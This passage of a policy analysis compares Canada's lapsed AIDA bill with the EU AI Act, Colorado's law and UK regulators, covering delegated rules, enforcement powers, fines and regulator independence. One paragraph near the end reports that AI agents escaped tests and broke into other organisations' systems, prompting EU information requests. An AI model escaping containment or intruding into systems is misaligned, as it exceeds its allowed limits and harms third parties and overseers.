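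AIDA would have treated most general-purpose systems more strictly than the EU AI Act does. A small company with a modest chatbot would have had to arrange an outside assessment in Canada, while in the EU it would mainly have had to meet documentation and copyright requirements. The difference was smaller for developers of the largest models, since much of their work on the EU's systemic-risk duties would have counted towards meeting AIDA's section 7.

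AIDA would also have been stricter than the EU on open-source developers. The EU exempts providers of free and open-source models from the documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk, though they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. AIDA had no such exemption. On copyright, however, AIDA required less than the EU does, and Sookman criticised that too.

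His broader warning was that a middle-sized country took a risk by basing its rules on an unfinished foreign law. Later events support him. The EU postponed its high-risk duties and revised some of its definitions in 2026. His American point of comparison was President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Even if AIDA had perfectly matched both the EU and US rules in late 2023, it would have needed amending within three years.

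### Canada's narrower measures of 2026

After AIDA lapsed, Canada still had a voluntary code of conduct for generative AI, launched in 2023. On 10 June 2026 the government introduced Bill C-34, which would impose binding safety duties on social media and chatbot companies and create a Digital Safety Commission to enforce them, according to the Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*.

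The bill covers publicly available chatbots that can simulate a lasting human-like relationship. According to Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026), a law firm's summary, a chatbot must also either have more users than a number set by regulation or be designated by the cabinet. Its operator would have to reduce the risk that it produces harmful content, such as material that incites violence, and guard against it posing as a human or a licensed professional, or manipulating users into emotional dependence on it. The operator would also have to publish a safety plan that includes its risk assessments and any criteria it has for alerting the police. Penalties could reach the greater of 3% of global revenue or $10 million, and fines for offences could be higher.

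Some of these duties resemble parts of the amended AIDA but are more specific. If a user expresses an intention to commit suicide, the chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. AIDA had no such rule for individual conversations, and its main response to serious harm was to stop the whole system. C-34 is narrower than AIDA on synthetic content. It would require social media companies to label realistic fakes on their platforms, while AIDA would have required makers of general-purpose systems to make their output identifiable wherever it appeared.

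C-34 has drawn one of the main complaints made about AIDA, that it leaves too much to regulations. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of the advocacy group AI Governance and Safety Canada, called the bill an important first step but said its effectiveness would depend on the details (The Canadian Press, *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’*, 2026). In *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026), Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, counted dozens of key issues left open. One MP claimed that settling them all would take a 1,500-page bill, which Geist called implausible.

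C-34 has not yet reached clause-by-clause study, the stage C-27 never finished. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reported on 5 December that the House of Commons heritage committee had one day of public testimony left and would turn to amendments in the new year. The governing Liberals now have the majority they lacked when C-27 stalled.

The government is also considering wider rules on transparency. ISED's *Have your say on advancing AI transparency in Canada* (2026) opened a two-month consultation on 23 July. The consultation asked about AI-generated content, disclosure to users, information about AI systems, serious incidents, and AI agents, which carry out tasks such as shopping on a user's behalf. The amended AIDA had provisions on the first four.

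In *An AI Transparency Act for Canada*, Geist (2026) responded by proposing a separate statute that would make companies disclose their safety policies, the works they use as training data and government demands for user data. He also warned that the new privacy bill, C-36, was unlikely to make automated decisions more transparent before 2030. The ministry has promised to publish a summary of the responses but has not committed to legislation.

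## Who would have written the detailed rules, and who would have enforced them?

In March 2023 Elizabeth May, a Green MP, complained in the House of Commons that AIDA left its central category to be defined in regulations that nobody had written. "When will we know what the bill means?" she asked, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca.

Most modern statutes leave some detail to delegated regulation, meaning binding rules that a government or agency makes under a power from the legislature. AIDA left unusually important matters to it. According to the Library of Parliament's summary of the tabled text, the Governor in Council, in practice the federal cabinet, would have set the criteria for high-impact systems and defined the "material harm" that companies had to report. The minister would have made rules on narrower matters, such as record-keeping. Under section 36, which Deeth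 Williams Wall reproduce, the cabinet could also have decided when unequal treatment by an AI system was justified and therefore not biased output. For instance, it could have ruled that a car insurer's software may charge young drivers more.

The November 2023 amendments moved the list of high-impact uses into the bill, but regulations would still have determined what most of the duties required. A company would have had to meet eight requirements before releasing a high-impact system. All except the duty to test whether the safeguards worked depended on regulations, either directly or through the rules for machine learning models. One of the eight was to take "all measures prescribed by regulation", so the cabinet could have added requirements that Parliament had never discussed.

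The EU AI Act itself sets out a company's obligations in much more detail. It requires that the training data for a high-risk system be relevant and sufficiently representative, that the system log events automatically, and that the people overseeing it be able to stop it. An annex lists what the technical documentation must contain.

The EU delegates the technical detail below that level. European standards bodies write standards, and a provider that follows one the Commission has accepted is presumed to have met the matching duty. The Commission also publishes guidelines on how it interprets the Act, but these do not bind the courts. The standards were late, so although European companies knew what they would have to achieve, many did not yet know how to prove they had achieved it. This delay was one of the main reasons the EU postponed its high-risk duties in 2026.

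Colorado's legislature also wrote the main duties into its statute, and it gave the attorney general the power to make rules for applying them. Draft rules under SB 26-189 came out in October 2026, no more than three months before the law was due to apply. The attorney general's rules cannot add to the kinds of consequential decision listed in the statute. New agency rules in Colorado also expire unless the legislature passes a bill to extend them.

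### Factors to weigh and conditions to meet

Under section 36.1 of the amended text, the cabinet could have added, changed or deleted a class of high-impact uses by regulation. It first had to take four factors into account:

- the risk of adverse impacts on the economy, society and individuals, including their health, safety and internationally recognised rights
- the severity and extent of those impacts
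- the social and economic circumstances of the people affected
- whether another federal or provincial law already regulated the uses adequately

Sookman objected that the cabinet had to do no more than consider these factors, so it could have concluded that another law already dealt with a risk and then regulated anyway. He also complained that the list left out the effects of regulation on trade and innovation, and whether Canada's trading partners had similar rules. He was right about this, because the first factor mentions the economy but refers to damage done by AI, not the cost of regulating it.

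Under Article 7 of the EU AI Act, the Commission may add a use to Annex III only if the use falls within one of the annex's eight existing areas and poses a risk at least as great as the uses already listed. It may remove a use only if the use no longer poses a significant risk and its removal would not lower the overall level of protection. When it assesses risk, the Commission must also consider the system's benefits and how easily people can reverse a bad outcome. The European Parliament and the Council then have three months, extendable to six, to block the change.

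Canada's Parliament has a weaker check on regulations. A joint committee of the House and Senate reviews them after the government makes them. It can start the process of revoking one, but it considers legality and drafting, not whether the policy is wise.

The Commission could not, for example, use Article 7 to make companion chatbots high-risk, because no area of Annex III covers them as such. Canada's cabinet could have added them to AIDA's schedule after weighing the four factors. It could also have deleted employment from the schedule, which would have exempted recruitment tools from the high-impact duties without a vote in Parliament.

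AIDA and the EU Act differ only in degree on the assessment of risk. The Commission has considerable discretion in deciding whether one risk is as great as another, and a Canadian court could have struck down a regulation if the cabinet had ignored one of the four factors. The EU Act's limit to eight areas is a difference in kind, because the Commission cannot go beyond them however serious the risk. The two laws differ even more over the duties themselves. The cabinet would not have had to consider the four factors when writing those rules, and the bill contained no comparable list for them.

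### The "shell of a law" objection

Sookman called AIDA, as introduced, "nothing but a shell of a law". He thought the amendments had not fixed the problem, because Parliament would still have had almost no say in what companies had to do. He proposed putting principles in the Act that every regulation had to follow, and cited as a model a UK bill that required any burden on a business to be proportionate to the benefits. Such a principle would have given companies grounds to challenge an excessive regulation, and the technical detail could still have stayed out of the statute.

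The government answered that AI changes quickly and the law had to keep up. In its guide to the amendments, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada said that the government could also amend schedules to other Canadian laws on dangerous products, such as the Transportation of Dangerous Goods Act and the Hazardous Products Act. For the fourth factor, on overlap with other laws, it cited section 93(4) of the Canadian Environmental Protection Act, which it said had "the same intent".

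The environmental precedent supports Sookman. Section 93(4) bars the cabinet from regulating a toxic substance in a way that duplicates another federal law, if the cabinet believes the other law gives enough protection. AIDA only required the cabinet to take such a law into account. Copying the precedent would have met one of his objections.

The comparison with dangerous goods is better but also has a weakness. A laboratory can test whether a chemical is explosive or corrosive, but no similar test can settle whether software is used "in matters relating to" employment. Parliament would therefore have given the cabinet more room for judgement than it does with chemicals.

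Later events have also weakened the argument about speed, because the EU and Colorado changed their rules quickly without leaving most of them to regulations. The EU amended its statute in about eight months, from the Commission's proposal of the Digital Omnibus in November 2025 to its entry into force in July 2026, and Colorado replaced its whole law in one legislative session. By comparison, the Government of Canada's companion document allowed two years for preparing the first regulations. However, the EU and Colorado were both responding to a deadline, and both mainly postponed or removed duties, which is easier than agreeing on new ones. Canadian ministers also had reason to doubt that their own Parliament would act quickly, since it had C-27 before it for two and a half years.

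### The minister and the Commissioner

The tabled text gave all enforcement powers to the minister. The minister could demand a company's records, make it pay for an audit and order it to fix the problems the audit found. If a high-impact system posed a serious risk of imminent harm, the minister could order the company to stop using it. An order that the minister filed in the Federal Court had the force of a court order. The minister could delegate these powers to an AI and Data Commissioner, a senior official in the same ministry, but did not have to appoint one.

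The amendments would have given the Commissioner direct powers to investigate. The Commissioner could have ordered a company to hand over its accountability framework, or to say whether it considered its system high-impact. If the Commissioner ordered the latter, the Commissioner would have had to tell the company whether its assessment was right, and why. This would have helped companies that were unsure whether AIDA's broad classes covered their systems, although the bill gave them no right to ask for a ruling.

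The Commissioner could enter business premises, copy data and test the AI system if he or she had reasonable grounds to believe that a company had broken the rules or was likely to. Under the tabled text, the minister could only order the company to audit itself or hire an auditor.

The minister could ask the Commissioner to carry out an audit, but the Commissioner had to refuse, with written reasons, if there were no grounds for one. Only the minister could order a company to correct a breach or withdraw a system, and the bill did not require the minister to act on a damning audit or to give reasons for not acting. The minister could also have left the post of Commissioner empty and exercised the Commissioner's powers personally.

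In the EU, the same body can investigate a company and penalise it. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models. The Commission can demand documents, test a model, restrict its sale and fine the provider. National authorities will have similar powers over most high-risk systems. Colorado's attorney general investigates companies and takes them to court. In the UK, each regulator enforces its own statute, so the Information Commissioner deals with data protection, the Equality and Human Rights Commission with discrimination, and the Financial Conduct Authority with the conduct of banks and insurers.

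### Maximum fines

| Law | Breach | Maximum fine for a company |
|---|---|---|
| AIDA, section 30 | Duties in Part 1; obstructing or misleading officials | C$10 million or 3% of global revenue |
| AIDA, section 40 | General criminal offences in Part 2 | C$25 million or 5% of global revenue |
| EU AI Act, Article 99 | Banned practices | €35 million or 7% of global turnover |
| EU AI Act, Article 99 | Duties on high-risk systems; transparency duties | €15 million or 3% of global turnover |
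| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Duties on general-purpose AI models | €15 million or 3% of global turnover |
| Colorado Consumer Protection Act | Breach of the state's AI law | US$20,000 per violation |
| UK Data Protection Act 2018 | Most serious data protection breaches | £17.5 million or 4% of global turnover |

Where there are two figures, the higher one is normally the limit. The AIDA figures are for prosecution on indictment, the more serious form. An individual convicted of a Part 2 offence could also have gone to prison for up to five years less a day.

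Sookman considered AIDA's penalties disproportionate because they were much harsher than those in comparable Canadian laws on consumer products, food and drugs. They were in line with the EU's for large companies but much higher for small ones, because Article 99 of the EU AI Act caps fines on small and medium-sized companies at a fixed amount or a percentage of revenue, whichever is lower. For breaking an ordinary duty, a start-up with annual revenue of 2 million, in dollars or euros, could have been fined up to C$10 million in Canada, five times its revenue, compared with €60,000 in the EU, or 3% of its revenue. AIDA did give companies a defence if they could show that they had taken due care to prevent the breach.

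Colorado's maximum penalty is US$20,000 per violation, and the state's consumer protection law counts a separate violation for each consumer affected. An employer that failed to give the required notice to 1,000 applicants could in theory owe US$20 million.

AIDA's fines required a criminal conviction, which is slow and hard to obtain. Section 29 also provided for administrative penalties, which an official can impose without a trial. These would probably have been the usual sanction. The bill let the cabinet decide how large they would be, who would impose them and how companies could appeal, and the amendments did not change this.

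### The ministry's two jobs

ISED's mandate includes attracting investment, promoting innovation and increasing Canada's share of world trade. Liauw and Krishnamurthy argued that the ministry could not be trusted to police an industry it was also trying to expand. They cited 2014 OECD guidance that recommends keeping regulators at arm's length from government and not giving them conflicting goals. They wanted a body like Canada's Privacy Commissioner, who reports to Parliament rather than to a minister.

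ISED acknowledged the concern in the same guide and promised a centre of expertise structurally separate from the ministry's other work. It also said the Commissioner would be able to carry out key functions independently. Under the amended text, the Commissioner could have refused a minister's request for a groundless audit. But the text did not give the Commissioner a fixed term or protection from dismissal, and the decision to order a company to change its product remained political. If a Canadian AI company had warned that an order would eliminate hundreds of jobs, the minister hearing that warning would also have been responsible for attracting AI investment.

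Liauw and Krishnamurthy urged Canada to follow the European model, but they were writing about the Commission's 2021 proposal, which relied mainly on national authorities. The final Act requires those authorities to act independently and impartially, and AIDA had no such requirement. For general-purpose models, however, the EU chose an arrangement closer to AIDA's. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, both enforces the Act and promotes AI in Europe. Independence from ministers does not always remove the conflict between regulating AI and promoting it. A 2025 law requires the UK's independent data protection regulator to have regard to innovation and competition.

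The European Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' computer systems. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies voluntarily gave documents to the Commission's AI Office, but that the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in October that the office had "started enforcing these rules".

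Bloomberg's sources say the Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or January, but the Commission itself says only that it is assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

These events suggest that an enforcer inside an executive body can act against leading developers within months. They are weaker evidence about the conflict that worried Liauw and Krishnamurthy, because OpenAI and Anthropic are American and the Commission has not had to choose between enforcing the law and helping a European company. ISED would have faced that choice with Canadian companies.

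The cases have also led lawyers to doubt that the EU Act, with its exemption for research, covers incidents that happened during testing. The amended AIDA had a similar limit, so a Canadian Commissioner would probably have faced the same objection.

### The case for existing regulators

Sookman opposed a central AI regulator. He wanted a "hub and spoke" model, similar to the UK's, in which each existing agency would regulate AI in its own field and receive more money and expertise to do so. Health Canada would deal with medical AI, the federal banking supervisor with AI in banks, and human rights commissions with bias. He argued that ISED would have to hire large numbers of people to learn about industries that other agencies already understood. He also expected constitutional challenges, since many of the uses on AIDA's list, such as health care and employment, are largely provincial matters.

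He overstated one of his examples, writing that if Health Canada's rules on medical devices were inadequate, ISED would have to take over any further regulation of the devices. AIDA would not have taken away any of Health Canada's powers, and the amendments would have let the Commissioner share information with other regulators and help them with AI. But the amendments would not have given those regulators any power to enforce AIDA or write rules under it, which was his main complaint.

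His plan for dealing with bias would have left a gap. The Canadian Human Rights Commission covers only federally regulated organisations, and provincial bodies cover most other employers. All of them rely heavily on complaints, a weakness ISED had already pointed out. By contrast, AIDA would have required the seller of a recruitment tool to check it for bias before the first sale.

Britain's experience shows that existing regulators can act without waiting for an AI law, but that their powers may be disputed or incomplete. The Information Commissioner fined Clearview AI £7.5 million in May 2022, a month before Champagne tabled AIDA. A tribunal overturned the fine in October 2023, finding that the commissioner had no jurisdiction, and a higher tribunal did not reverse that finding until October 2025. No British regulator has a general power to inspect the developers of the most capable models,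 which helps explain why the government asked Parliament for one in October 2026.

New AI laws are also open to legal challenge. xAI's lawsuit could delay Colorado's SB 26-189 before the attorney general has brought any cases under it. Sookman's approach has a practical advantage here, because a company would find it much harder to challenge the whole of an established equality or data protection law.

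The EU has combined the two models by writing one set of duties for high-risk systems but giving much of the enforcement to authorities that already knew the industries. Financial supervisors, for example, will normally check the high-risk AI that banks use in their financial services. Canada could have done the same by keeping AIDA's duties and letting the federal banking supervisor enforce them in banks.
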